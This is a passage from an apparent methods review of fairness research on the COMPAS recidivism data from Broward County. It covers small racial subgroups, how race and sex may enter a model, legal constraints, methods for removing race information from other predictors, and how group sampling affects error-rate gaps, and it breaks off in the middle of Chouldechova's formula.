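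Age also has no natural groups. In nine papers that used the Portuguese bank's marketing records, Simson and colleagues found three different ways of splitting age into two groups. ProPublica's three age bands are the obvious choice for COMPAS, and all are large. The filtered file has 1,347 people under 25, 3,532 aged 25 to 45 and 1,293 over 45. The recorded ages behind these counts are too high, so anyone comparing age groups should recalculate age at screening first.

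### Combinations of attributes

Fair treatment of Black defendants and of women, each taken as a whole, does not guarantee fair treatment of Black women. Testing this requires separate figures for each combination, and the number of people falls quickly. These are the combinations of race and sex in the filtered file:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 2,626 | 549 |
| White | 1,621 | 482 |
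| Hispanic | 427 | 82 |
| Other | 285 | 58 |
| Asian | 29 | 2 |
| Native American | 9 | 2 |

The four combinations of Black or white with male or female are large enough to study. The group of 82 Hispanic women is borderline. If they were re-arrested at the same rate as Hispanic defendants overall, about 30 would have a new arrest, and about nine of those would be in a 30% test sample. Adding the three age bands to race and sex makes 36 combinations. At least two of these are empty, because the dataset has only two Asian women and two Native American women, too few for either group to have someone in every age band.

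The table also suggests that differences in the proportion of women explain little of the 13-point gap in re-arrest rates between Black and white defendants. Women make up 17% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants, and their re-arrest rate is about 13 percentage points lower than men's, so this difference would account for less than one point of the gap.

### Dropping, merging or reporting small groups

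Dropping the smaller groups leaves a clear comparison that matches most of the published literature, but the results then apply only to Black and white defendants. This limit should appear in a paper's conclusions as well as its methods. The smaller groups rarely need to be dropped from the training data too, since a model can be trained on all 7,214 people even if the main comparison covers 6,150 of them.

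Merging groups keeps everyone in the comparison, but the merged group's average may not describe any of its members. Comparing Black defendants with everyone else is the more defensible way to merge, because it relies on the label that was most consistent in San Francisco and changes the measured gaps by no more than three points. The second group should be called "non-Black", since 30% of its members are not white. Comparing white defendants with everyone else is hard to justify in these data, because it combines the group with the highest false positive rate and the people with the lowest.

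Simson and colleagues recommend reporting every group with its uncertainty. This works well for Hispanic defendants but less well for "Other", where the estimates are fairly precise but the category has no clear meaning. For Asian and Native American defendants, the uncertainty ranges are so wide that printing a rate beside them would mostly mislead readers, and reporting the raw counts is more honest.

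A reasonable default is to report results for Black, white and Hispanic defendants separately with uncertainty ranges, give only counts for Asian and Native American defendants, and exclude these two groups from any summary based on the largest gap between groups. If a method can handle only two groups, a researcher can apply it to Black and white defendants and check how it changes the error rates for the 637 Hispanic defendants.

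## Why race is left out of the predictors but kept for measuring fairness

Most studies of the Broward County data train a model without the race column because of legal and moral objections to judging people by race. They then use the column to check whether the model's errors fall unequally across racial groups. Because age and criminal record differ between these groups, a model trained without race still gives Black and white defendants very different predictions.

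### Four roles for race

| Role of race | Example | Does the model need a new defendant's race? | Can two people alike except in race get different predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input at prediction | a race column in a logistic regression | yes | yes |
| Used only in training | a penalty for unequal average predictions | no | no |
| Used in a later adjustment | a different cutoff for each group | yes | yes |
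| Used only to measure results | false positive rates by race | no | no |

A training penalty adds a term to the prediction error that training minimises. The term is λ times the squared gap between the groups' average predictions, and the researcher chooses λ. A larger λ narrows the gap but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The finished formula contains no race term, so it gives identical records the same prediction, but its coefficients depend on the race of the people in the training data.

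A later adjustment keeps the model's scores but changes how the researcher turns them into predictions. Suppose a model gives a Black defendant and a white defendant each a 45% chance of re-arrest, and the researcher equalises error rates with a cutoff of 50% for Black defendants and 40% for white defendants. The white defendant is then predicted to be re-arrested and the Black defendant is not.

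A model can also use race without listing it among its inputs. *Robust probabilistic inference via a constrained transport metric* (Chakraborty, Bhattacharya and Pati, 2023) predicts the COMPAS score from covariates that omit race, using a small sample with equal numbers from two racial groups. But its model has one set of coefficients for African-American defendants and another for everyone else, so the user has to know which group a new person belongs to before scoring them. The model is mathematically the same as a single model that includes race and its product with every other predictor. Two people with identical records can therefore get different scores.

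To test whether a method uses race when it makes predictions, a researcher can copy the test data, change only the race column, rerun every step, including any preprocessing, and check whether any prediction changes.

### Reasons for leaving race out

Under the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, courts allow a government decision explicitly based on race only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test known as strict scrutiny. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), a Texas death penalty case, an expert had testified that being Black made the defendant more likely to be violent. The Supreme Court said it would be plainly unconstitutional for a state to argue that someone is dangerous because of his race. A state that used a risk score with a coefficient for race would similarly be judging how dangerous someone is partly by his race.

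Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) explain in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that the equal protection doctrine forbids government agents to act with a discriminatory purpose. Disparate impact, a separate doctrine, can make a practice illegal for its unjustified effects alone, but it comes mostly from statutes on employment, housing and similar matters. A tool that ignores race and still scores Black defendants higher is therefore much harder to challenge than one that uses race openly.

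Between 2018 and 2026, the legal barrier to using race explicitly rose further, and federal pressure against unequal effects weakened. Corbett-Davies and Goel could cite race-conscious university admissions as a permitted use of race. Humerick's *Reprogramming Fairness* (2020) proposed sentencing algorithms modelled on those admissions, which would take race into account to equalise error rates. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which removed the model for Humerick's proposal. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department dropped disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which cover bodies that receive its funding, including many police forces and courts.

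These legal rules do not stop a researcher from putting race into a model of public records, since the experiment decides nobody's bail, but they do limit which methods a court could adopt. Race as an input and race-specific cutoffs both classify defendants by race at the moment of decision. A training penalty uses race only while the model is being fitted, although it is less clear whether a government agency may do even that. Measuring error rates by race is the least open to legal challenge of the four, because it changes no one's score.

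COMPAS does not take race as an input, so a model without race makes a fairer comparison with it. Some developers also exclude race for a moral reason. *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (Johndrow and Lum, 2017) quotes a press release for another recidivism model, whose creators left race out because "we do not want to punish people longer because of their race."

### Why the column has to stay

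If race were deleted from the file, researchers could not check how the model treats racial groups. ProPublica could find the difference in false positive rates only because the sheriff's records gave each defendant's race. Researchers also need the column to apply a fairness penalty during training, to set a separate cutoff for each group, or to check whether either method worked.

Researchers can also use the race column to measure how strongly race is associated with an individual prediction, even if the model never received race. The method from Mase and colleagues starts with everyone in the data, narrows the group to people who resemble one defendant on some variable, and records how the average prediction changes. In the two-year file, 46.0% of all defendants have a medium or high score. Narrowing the group to Black defendants raises the share to 58.8%, a shift of almost 13 percentage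 points, although COMPAS does not use race. Methods that swap values between people cannot measure this association, because swapping a variable the model does not use leaves its predictions unchanged.

The full method repeats this with the variables in every possible order and averages the shifts, so that it does not attribute to race alone differences that are also associated with age or prior offences. It needs only the predictions, so it can be used on a proprietary tool. Mase and colleagues acknowledge that assigning importance to a variable the model does not use is controversial. The result describes an association and cannot show that changing a defendant's race would have changed the score.

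### What leaving race out does not change

Johndrow and Lum tested six common predictors in the Broward data and found that none was independent of race. The evidence was strongest for adult priors (p ≈ 10⁻⁵⁷) and age (p ≈ 10⁻⁴⁸), but even the weakest result, for other juvenile offences, had a p-value below one in a million. P-values this small show that the links are real but don't measure their size, which is also considerable. The median Black defendant was six years younger at screening than the median white defendant.

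They then trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on these six predictors without race. At a 50% cutoff, the false positive rate was 24% for African-American defendants, 13% for white defendants and 12% for Hispanic defendants. Omitting race still left a gap of 11 percentage points between African-American and white defendants.

Adding race to the predictors would have changed little. In *Removing the influence of a group variable in high-dimensional predictive modelling*, Aliverti, Lum and colleagues (2018) trained logistic regressions on the Broward data with and without race. With race, the AUC was 0.714 and accuracy was 67.1%; without it, they were 0.712 and 66.9%. Both models predicted lower risks for white defendants. Excluding race therefore reduces accuracy by almost nothing, but researchers should not expect it to remove much of the disparity.

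Dressel and Farid found much the same when people made the predictions. They showed each of 400 online participants short descriptions of 50 real defendants, which gave sex, age, charge and criminal history but not race. Another 400 saw the same descriptions with race added. The table compares the results of the participants' majority vote on each defendant with COMPAS's results for the same 1,000 defendants.

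| | People, race hidden | People, race shown | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.0% | 66.5% | 65.2% |
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 37.1% | 40.0% | 40.4% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 27.2% | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| False negative rate, Black defendants | 29.2% | 30.1% | 30.9% |
| False negative rate, white defendants | 40.3% | 42.1% | 47.9% |

Participants who did not know a defendant's race still produced a 10-point gap in false positive rates. Showing race widened the gap to 14 points, but Dressel and Farid found no significant effect on overall accuracy or fairness. Most of the disparity came from the other facts in the descriptions. The experiment is weaker evidence about judges, who usually see the defendant and have more at stake than an online participant.

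### Stripping race out of the other predictors

Before training, a researcher can try to remove any information about race from the other predictors. Johndrow and Lum do this by replacing each value with one based on the person's rank within their racial group. In a hypothetical example, three priors might put a Black defendant at the 60th percentile of Black defendants and a white defendant at the 75th percentile of white defendants. If the 60th percentile of the whole file is two priors and the 75th is four, the Black defendant's adjusted count is two and the white defendant's is four.

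A combination of variables can still reveal race after each has been adjusted separately, so Johndrow and Lum adjust them in sequence, starting with age, then priors given race and adjusted age, and so on through the juvenile counts and sex. Because many people share the same count, the method assigns each person a random rank within that count's range. To reduce the effect of this randomness on predictions, they suggest averaging over 50 adjusted copies of the data.

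After the adjustment, the predicted risks had nearly the same distribution in every racial group, which is demographic parity. The AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. Other measures changed more:

| Random forest by Johndrow and Lum | Black defendants | White defendants | Hispanic defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, race omitted | 24% | 13% | 12% |
| False positive rate, predictors adjusted | 18% | 22% | 19% |
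| Positive predictive value, race omitted | 71% | 67% | 66% |
| Positive predictive value, predictors adjusted | 75% | 63% | 65% |
| Accuracy, race omitted | 67% | 68% | 67% |
| Accuracy, predictors adjusted | 67% | 68% | 70% |

The gap in false positives between Black and white defendants shrank from 11 points to 4 and changed direction, but the gap in positive predictive value grew from 4 points to 12. By Northpointe's standard, the adjusted model is less fair than the original and now disadvantages white defendants.

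Johndrow and Lum reject that standard for these data because it treats re-arrest as a sound measure of re-offending. They argue that, since nobody knows how much of the difference in arrests comes from policing, the reasonable starting point is to assume that the groups pose the same risk. Their position is coherent, but it replaces one unproven assumption with another. If part of the difference in arrests reflects a difference in offending, the adjustment will understate risk in one group and overstate it in the other.

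Aliverti and colleagues offer a faster method for data with many predictors. It compresses the predictors into a smaller number of components, each a weighted combination of the originals, and subtracts from each component the part that a linear regression on race would predict. For person *i* and component *j*, the adjusted value is

*s*ᵢⱼ = (original value)ᵢⱼ − λⱼ*z*ᵢ,

where *z*ᵢ codes the person's race and λⱼ is the regression coefficient, unrelated to the penalty weight above. The adjusted components have no correlation with race, and neither do predictions from a model that is linear in them.

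They applied this to 64 variables from the Broward data, including interactions, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. The AUC of a logistic regression fell from 0.712 to 0.708, which they call almost a "free lunch". Other measures worsened somewhat more. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points and the false positive rate rose from 28% to 34%, partly because the adjusted model labelled more people as future recidivists. With a random forest, the AUC dropped to 0.642. A random forest can pick up curved relationships that the linear adjustment misses, so the adjustment reduces its accuracy without providing the guarantee. They compared white defendants with everyone else, a coding that understates the gaps in these data, and did not report error rates by race.

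Both methods need a new defendant's race to adjust the record, and two people with identical records but different races get different adjusted records. Although the final model has no race column, the procedure as a whole uses race as an input at prediction. A court that excluded race for legal reasons would have trouble adopting either method.

### Direct and indirect effects on the COMPAS score

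Stripping out every association with race treats all of them as illegitimate. Causal analysis tries to separate them by how they arise. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* distinguishes three sources of the racial difference in COMPAS scores:

- a direct effect, which is the change in the score if race changed and the criminal record did not;
- an indirect effect, which works through something race influences, such as the number of prior offences;
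- a spurious effect, which comes from causes that race and the score have in common, such as where a person lives.

The researchers compared Black defendants with everyone else and counted a decile score above 5 as high, one point higher than the usual cutoff. About 49% of Black defendants and 23.5% of the others had high scores, a gap of 25.4 percentage points. The researchers put the direct and indirect effects of race at zero and the spurious effect at 23 to 28 percentage points.

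An algorithm inferred a diagram of which variables influence which, and the researchers refined it with their own assumptions. The final diagram has no path from race to the score, either directly or through the criminal record, so the direct and indirect effects had to be zero and were not estimated from the scores. The spurious effect therefore had to equal the whole gap.

A direct effect of zero is expected, since the tool does not take race as an input. The missing indirect effect is much harder to accept. The example the researchers use to introduce their method includes an arrow from race to prior record, because a judge may be stricter with some defendants. If police and courts in Broward County treated people differently by race, part of the 25 points is an indirect effect. The researchers caution that a different diagram would change the findings. They also argue that the spurious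 effect can be unfair, since a score that reflects a defendant's neighbourhood can disadvantage Black people without using race.

### The case for using protected attributes

Corbett-Davies and Goel use "anti-classification" for the rule against using protected attributes, under which two people with the same unprotected characteristics must get the same decision. They argue that the rule can harm the people it is supposed to protect, because the same record can indicate different levels of risk in different groups. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected attributes where these help, and then apply one cutoff to everyone. Two people who differ only in race or sex might therefore get different risk estimates.

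Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made a related argument about university admissions in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018). Using data on American students, they found that a model given race predicted college performance better than one without it. A university that wanted to admit more Black students could use the first model to choose the Black applicants most likely to do well, and so admit more of them without lowering average performance. On this view, an institution that cares about fairness should pursue it through its decisions and keep its predictions as accurate as possible.

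In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2018), Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley criticised methods that use group membership in training but not in prediction. A model trained this way to narrow a gap between groups will give higher scores to people with characteristics typical of the disadvantaged group. In their hiring example, the model favours applicants with long hair, which helps long-haired men and hurts short-haired women. They showed that separate cutoffs for each group can achieve the same parity with less loss of accuracy.

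Something similar could happen in the Broward data. Black defendants are younger on average, so a penalty on the racial gap would make the model give youth less weight. The average gap would shrink and young white defendants would benefit, but the predicted risk of older Black defendants, who belong to the group the penalty was meant to help, would rise relative to everyone else's. A researcher can check for this by comparing predictions before and after the penalty, by age within each racial group.

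### Sex as the clearest example

The argument for including a protected attribute among the predictors is strongest for sex, because women with high scores had a lower risk of re-arrest (47.5%) than men with high scores (61.2%). A judge who assumes a high score means the same for both sexes will overestimate the risk for women. ProPublica took these figures from survival curves, which allow for incomplete follow-up, so they are lower than the re-arrest rates for high scores in the two-year file.

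A model without sex as a predictor produces this error because it gives the same prediction to men and women who are otherwise identical. If a man's probability of re-arrest is 50%, the odds ratio of 0.6 from Flores and colleagues puts that of an otherwise identical woman at 37.5%. In a group that is 81% male, like the two-year file, the model will predict about 47.6% for both, which is 10 points too high for the woman and only 2 points too low for the man.

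*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites research finding that COMPAS systematically places too many women in high-risk groups. It also says the score is calibrated by gender, meaning that men and women with equal scores carry equal risk, but ProPublica's figures for Broward County contradict this. The choice of measure matters for gender as it does for race. *Equal Confusion Fairness*, which uses the violence score, finds that predictions of re-arrest are right more often for men but that women have the lower false positive rate.

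Wisconsin has used separate risk tools for men and women, and its supreme court considered the use of gender in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis, charged as the driver in a drive-by shooting, received a six-year sentence after COMPAS rated him high risk. He argued, among other things, that considering gender violated his right to due process. He said COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said COMPAS used gender only to compare him with other men.

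The court held that COMPAS could use gender either way, because men and women re-offend at different rates and ignoring this would make the score less accurate. It also held that Loomis had not shown that the sentencing judge relied on gender. According to Humerick, the court allowed continued use of COMPAS if judges explained the other factors in their decisions and the reports carried warnings about the tool's limits. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

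*Loomis* is a limited precedent because it binds only Wisconsin courts and the defendant did not bring an equal protection claim, the usual way to challenge unequal treatment by sex. Courts apply a more lenient test to such claims than to claims about race. Under *Craig v. Boren* (1976), as quoted in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025), gender classifications must serve important governmental objectives and be "substantially related" to them. That paper reports an experiment on public attitudes to recidivism tools and concludes that age and sex, but not race, should count towards similarity when judging whether a tool treats similar people similarly.

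### Why the argument is weaker for race

There is little evidence in the Broward data that including race makes predictions more accurate. Black and white defendants with the same COMPAS score had similar re-arrest rates, whereas men and women with the same score did not. Adding race raised the AUC of Aliverti and colleagues' model by only 0.002. But a single race term shifts everyone in a group by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so it cannot change the order of people within the group. The benefit of including race that Kleinberg and colleagues describe comes largely from reordering people within groups, which requires predictors to have different effects in each group. Predictors are most likely to have different effects for Hispanic defendants, since Hamilton found that the COMPAS score predicted re-arrest less well for them.

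A more serious obstacle is that re-arrest is an imperfect measure of re-offending. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves say that fitting separate models to each group solves the problem only when the outcome is accurately measured. If Black defendants are more likely to be arrested for the same conduct, a model given race will learn this difference and raise their predicted risk. The same doubt applies to sex, because the difference in re-arrest rates between men and women could partly come from police being less willing to arrest women.

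Another objection would remain even with better data. A man who receives a higher score than a woman with the same record is penalized for the conduct of other men, which he cannot control. Supporters of inclusion can answer that every statistical prediction judges people by what others like them have done, whether the shared characteristic is sex, age or a prior conviction. But a prior conviction depends at least partly on what the defendant did, and sex and race do not.

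## How sampling by group changes the results

Researchers who exclude race from the predictors often still use it to choose the sample. The two-year file has 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, and some studies even out these numbers before training a model or draw a small sample with the same number from each group. These choices affect what the model learns and how precisely researchers can measure its errors, and one common design reverses which group appears to have the more reliable predictions.

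### Four designs

| Design | Black and white defendants used | Trained model | Measured results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,696 and 2,454 | Black defendants have 60% of the influence | as precise as the file allows |
| Equal numbers per group | up to 2,454 of each | each group has half of the influence | same group rates on average, but less precise; different pooled figures |
| Equal numbers by group and label | up to 1,932 of each, half with a new arrest | race no longer predicts re-arrest, and predicted risks shift | different predictive value and accuracy if the test data are balanced too |
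| Reweighting | 3,696 and 2,454 | each group has whatever influence the researcher chooses | no change in method if only the training data have weights |

Balancing by group and label means including equal numbers of people from each of the four combinations of race and outcome. The smallest combination in the two-year file is the 966 white defendants with a new arrest. Discarding people from the other three until they are the same size leaves 3,864 of the 6,150 Black and white defendants, while balancing by race alone leaves 4,908. Copying records from the smaller combinations, or generating artificial ones, avoids this loss but adds no new defendants.

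Reweighting keeps every defendant in the sample and changes how much the model's error on each one counts during training. A weight of 0.83 for each Black defendant and 1.25 for each white defendant would give the two groups equal total influence.

A researcher can sample the training and test data differently, for example by balancing the groups in the training data but keeping their original proportions in the test data.

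### Group rates and pooled figures

If a researcher picks 2,454 of the 3,696 Black defendants at random, COMPAS's false positive rate among them will still be 44.8% on average. The same holds for any rate calculated within one group. Pooled figures combine the groups, so they depend on the proportions. This table applies COMPAS's error rates in the two-year file to three mixtures of Black and white defendants:

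| Pooled figure | 10% Black | 50% Black | 60% Black, as in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40.6% | 45.4% | 46.6% |
| False positive rate | 25.2% | 33.0% | 35.2% |
| False negative rate | 45.2% | 36.5% | 34.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 59.7% | 61.5% | 61.9% |
| Accuracy | 66.7% | 65.4% | 65.1% |

The pooled false positive rate varies by ten points depending on how the groups are sampled, although no defendant's score changes. Sampling equal numbers from each group instead of keeping the file's proportions makes only a small difference, because the groups are already fairly close in size.

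*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) reports the same side effect. The researchers cut the larger protected group to the size of the smaller one without looking at outcomes, but the overall share of positive outcomes still changed because the outcome was associated with group membership. They also fully retuned their model on the balanced data. Retuning is good practice, but it means a change in the results can come from the new settings as well as the new sample.

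Some fairness measures are more sensitive to group proportions than others. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues, 2024) listed all 553 million ways in which 56 people in two groups could divide among correct and incorrect predictions. As the group proportions changed, the distributions of gaps in accuracy, predictive value and the share predicted positive changed shape, but those of gaps in false positive and false negative rates did not.

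This calculation treats all combinations of correct and incorrect predictions as equally likely, which they are not for a real model. The same researchers also trained six kinds of model on samples of 1,100 people from the Adult data, varying the share of women from 1% to 99%. All the measures were fairly stable. Group proportions therefore seem to matter less in practice than the calculation suggests, at least when both groups have the same base rate, as they did in those samples.

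### How precisely a sample measures the gap

Smaller samples give less precise group rates. If two groups have rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, measured on *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the standard error of the difference is

√[*r*₁(1 − *r*₁)/*n*₁ + *r*₂(1 − *r*₂)/*n*₂].

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. For false positive rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ count only the people with no new arrest. In the two-year file the standard error is

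√(0.448 × 0.552/1,795 + 0.235 × 0.765/1,488) = 0.016.

The 21-point gap therefore has an interval of about 3 points either way, from 18 to 25.

Suppose a researcher draws 100 people from each group. About 49 of the Black defendants and 61 of the white defendants will have no new arrest. The standard error of the gap in false positive rates rises to 0.089 and the interval to about 18 points either way, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 39 points. Roughly one such sample in three would show no statistically significant gap, even though the gap in the whole file is beyond reasonable doubt. The false negative rates come from about 51 Black and 39 white defendants, and the interval for the gap between them is 20 points either way, which is as large as the gap itself.

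Small samples also produce measured gaps where no real gap exists. If a model's underlying false positive rate were 35% for both groups, the measured rates would still differ by chance. Researchers usually report the size of the gap without its sign, so positive and negative errors do not cancel out, and the average reported gap is about 0.8 standard errors, or 7 points with 100 people per group.

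| People measured per group | 95% interval around the 21-point gap | Average measured gap if the true gap is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±18 points | 7.3 points |
| 250 | ±11 points | 4.6 points |
| 500 | ±8 points | 3.3 points |
| 1,000 | ±5.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 2,454 | ±3.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Everyone | ±3.2 points | 1.3 points |

These figures refer to the people on whom the researcher measures the errors. If a study sets aside 30% of a 200-person sample for testing, it measures errors on only about 30 people per group, and the interval widens to about plus or minus 32 points.

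Sampling uncertainty matters even when a study uses everyone. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) starts from all 5,278 Black and white defendants in the filtered file and evaluates its models on 2,112 of them. Its logistic regression was 67.1% accurate, with a 26.2-point gap between the groups' shares of positive predictions. Its boosted trees were 66.5% accurate, with a 22.2-point gap. If those 2,112 people are treated as a sample from a wider population, each gap has an interval of about 4 points either way. The difference between the two models is more certain than these intervals suggest, because both models made predictions for the same people.

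Small groups can be a problem even in a large sample. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) trained models with a fairness penalty on about 5,000 COMPAS records divided by age, gender and ethnicity. The penalty had a limited effect, which the paper attributes to the small number of people in many of these subgroups.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) tested subgroups in the same data over 20 random splits. In one small subgroup, the measured demographic parity gap looked like a violation, but its interval was too wide to confirm one. In a much larger subgroup, the gap was too small to trigger a simple cutoff, but the test could still distinguish it from zero. A fixed rule such as "a gap over 10 points is unfair" can therefore raise false alarms for small groups and miss real differences in large ones.

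Like a single measured gap, summaries of disparity across many groups tend to be too large. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that several common summaries exaggerate disparities even when a model performs identically for every group. One of these is the variance of the groups' results. Slides in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) correct it by subtracting the average squared standard error and reporting zero if the result is negative. For two groups, this means subtracting the gap's squared standard error from the squared gap. A measured gap of 12 points with a standard error of 9 becomes √(144 − 81), or about 8 points.

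### Distances between whole distributions

Some studies compare the groups' entire distributions of predicted scores instead of their error rates. A common choice is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. With 100 people in each group, a researcher can calculate the squared distance by sorting both sets of scores, pairing them in order from lowest to highest, and averaging the squared differences.

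This average is biased upward in small samples. Each difference between paired scores combines a real difference with random error. Positive and negative errors are equally likely, but they don't cancel out once the differences are squared, so they increase the average distance. The expected value of a squared difference is the true difference squared plus the variance of the estimate.

The bias is easy to calculate for scores spread evenly over a range. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, two random samples of 100 people from the same population have an average squared distance of 4/101, or about 0.04, even though the true distance is zero. With samples of 1,000, the average is about 0.004.

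A researcher can estimate this noise for any dataset by shuffling the race labels, recalculating the distance and repeating this many times. A measured distance means little unless it is clearly larger than the distances from shuffled labels. If the method involves tuning weights or other settings to reduce the distance, each repetition has to include that tuning.

### A study with 100 people per group

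Chakraborty and colleagues used a sample of 200 defendants in 2023, 100 of them African-American and 100 of other races. Their paper is mainly about statistical methods that resist outliers, and the COMPAS analysis illustrates another use for them.

They used a linear regression to predict the raw COMPAS score, not re-arrest, from six covariates: sex, age, marital status, legal status, supervision level and custody status. They left out the number of prior offences, the strongest predictor in most other models of these data. If the supervision level is the one that COMPAS recommends, it probably depends on the score, which would leak the target into the covariates.

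The method aims for demographic parity, measured with a modified Wasserstein distance between the two groups' predictions. It fits separate regression coefficients for each group. It weights the predictions for one group equally and chooses a weight for each person in the other group so that the two distributions of predictions match. The researchers tried one version that fits the regressions before choosing the weights and another that does both at once.

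Without any fairness constraint the distance was 0.72. It fell to 0.05 with the two-step version and to 0.02 with the simultaneous one.

The method's parameter λ\* balances evenness of the weights against closeness of the distributions. For these results, the researchers set it to zero, which means there is no penalty for uneven weights. The weights can then concentrate on the few people whose predictions help the distributions match. The distances of 0.05 and 0.02 show how closely the method can match two groups when it can give little weight to most people in one of them.

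The researchers also calculated the distances on the same 200 people they used to estimate the coefficients and weights. Marital, legal, supervision and custody status each have several categories, so each group's regression may have had a dozen or more coefficients estimated from 100 people. A model this flexible fits some of the noise in its sample, so the match will usually be worse for new defendants. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) uses COMPAS and other data to measure how the gap between fairness in training and fairness on unseen people changes as the training sample grows.

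The sample is large enough to show that the two groups' scores differ, because a distance of 0.72 is far above what chance would normally produce. It also shows that the method can reduce the distance in the data used to fit it. It cannot show how much the distance would fall for other defendants, or that the simultaneous version is better, since 0.05 and 0.02 come from a single sample. Repeating the analysis on many samples of 200, and measuring the distance on people left out of each, would address both points with little extra work, because the file has thousands of unused defendants.

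### How group proportions affect training

Equal numbers per group change a model because each group's errors count in proportion to its size. With two groups, training minimises

(1 − λ) × (average error for white defendants) + λ × (average error for Black defendants).

Here λ is the share of Black defendants in the training data and is unrelated to λ\* above. It is 0.60 for the two-year file and 0.50 after equal sampling. This change matters only if the best formula for predicting re-arrest from age and criminal record differs between the two groups. Otherwise, every value of λ leads to about the same model.

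The evidence suggests that removing Black defendants from the COMPAS training data changes the fitted formula too little to have much effect on the racial gap in error rates. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of the Black defendants from the training data and left the test data unchanged. They repeated each experiment ten times with a logistic regression and measured gaps of 0.17, 0.17, 0.16 and 0.16, respectively.

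The paper treats no re-arrest as the positive outcome, so its "true positive rate" is the share of people with no new arrest whom the model classified correctly. The gap in this rate is therefore the same as a gap of 16 or 17 points in false positive rates. A model trained without any Black defendants made errors about as unequal as those of a model trained on everyone. Removing people also shrank the training set by up to 60%, but the gap did not change.

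Overall accuracy is more sensitive to sampling by group. In *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) trained logistic regressions on age and number of priors, with Black defendants making up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training data. They tested each model on a sample in which half the defendants were Black and averaged the results over 20 runs. With 10% Black defendants in the training data, the ordinary model was 65.2% accurate and the best reweighted model was 66.8% accurate. With 30%, the difference was half a point, 66.1% against 66.6%.

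The results of these two experiments are compatible. A model trained mostly on white defendants may predict too few re-arrests in both groups, which lowers accuracy and moves both false positive rates in the same direction. The Broward file is much less imbalanced, since Black defendants make up 60% of the two groups. Changing λ from 0.60 to 0.50 should therefore affect the results much less than the extreme values in either experiment.

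Asiaee and Aryan also explain why reweighting can go too far. Heavy weights make a model depend on a few people. They measure the cost with λ²/*n*₁ + (1 − λ)²/*n*₀, where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers in the two groups. One divided by this quantity gives an effective sample size:

| Sample | Method of giving each group half of the influence | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Black and 900 white defendants | reweighting | 360 |
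| 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants | reweighting | 5,899 |
| 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants | discarding 1,242 Black defendants | 4,908 |

Reweighting the Broward data to give the groups equal influence loses the equivalent of about 250 people, while discarding records loses 1,242. Reweighting is therefore better unless the training software cannot use weights.

For more unequal groups, Asiaee and Aryan recommend using cross-validation to choose a λ between the training share and the target share. Cross-validation tests each candidate on parts of the training data left out of the fitting. If Black defendants are 10% of the training data and 50% of the target population, this might mean weighting them to 40%. In a hard case from the Adult data, with 500 people of whom 1% were women, accuracy was 81.3% with full reweighting, 82.1% with ordinary training and 82.3% with the intermediate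 version.

A mismatch between training and test proportions can also make a fairness method look better than it is. In another Adult experiment, women were 5% of the training data and 50% of the test data. A model with a demographic parity penalty reached 76.2% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for ordinary training, so the penalty seemed to improve accuracy. The intermediate reweighting reached 77.5% without any fairness penalty. The penalty had partly corrected for the mismatch, but its accuracy was 1.3 points lower than that of reweighting alone. On COMPAS, with 30% Black defendants in training, adding the penalty to the reweighted model lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 62.1%.

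Another way to avoid discarding people's records is to balance the groups within each batch, the small set of rows that a training algorithm processes at a time. On the Adult data, *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* found that this made several fairness methods work better on people who weren't in the training data.

Balancing group sizes cannot correct biased outcome labels. Ceccon and colleagues also changed favourable labels in the disadvantaged group to unfavourable ones. When they changed all of these labels, the gap for sex on the Adult data rose from 0.08 to 0.55. On COMPAS, the gap moved between 0.15 and 0.21 with no significant change, which they attribute to the predictors' weak association with race. The AUC for predicting race from the COMPAS predictors was 0.69, compared with 0.93 for predicting sex in the Adult data. Because the experiment added errors to labels that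 may already contain some, it cannot measure the bias already in the arrest records.

### Chouldechova's formula

Balancing by label changes the base rate, and a formula from Chouldechova shows how this affects measures of the model's performance. In a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, *pN* people have a new arrest, and the model correctly predicts re-arrest for (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* people have no new arrest, and the model wrongly predicts re-arrest for FPR × (1 − *p*)*N* of them.

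If the positive predictive value is PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong predictions of re-arrest for every correct one, which gives

FPR × (1 − *p*)*N* = (1 − FNR) × *pN* × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)*N* gives Chouldechova's version of the predictive-value formula used earlier:

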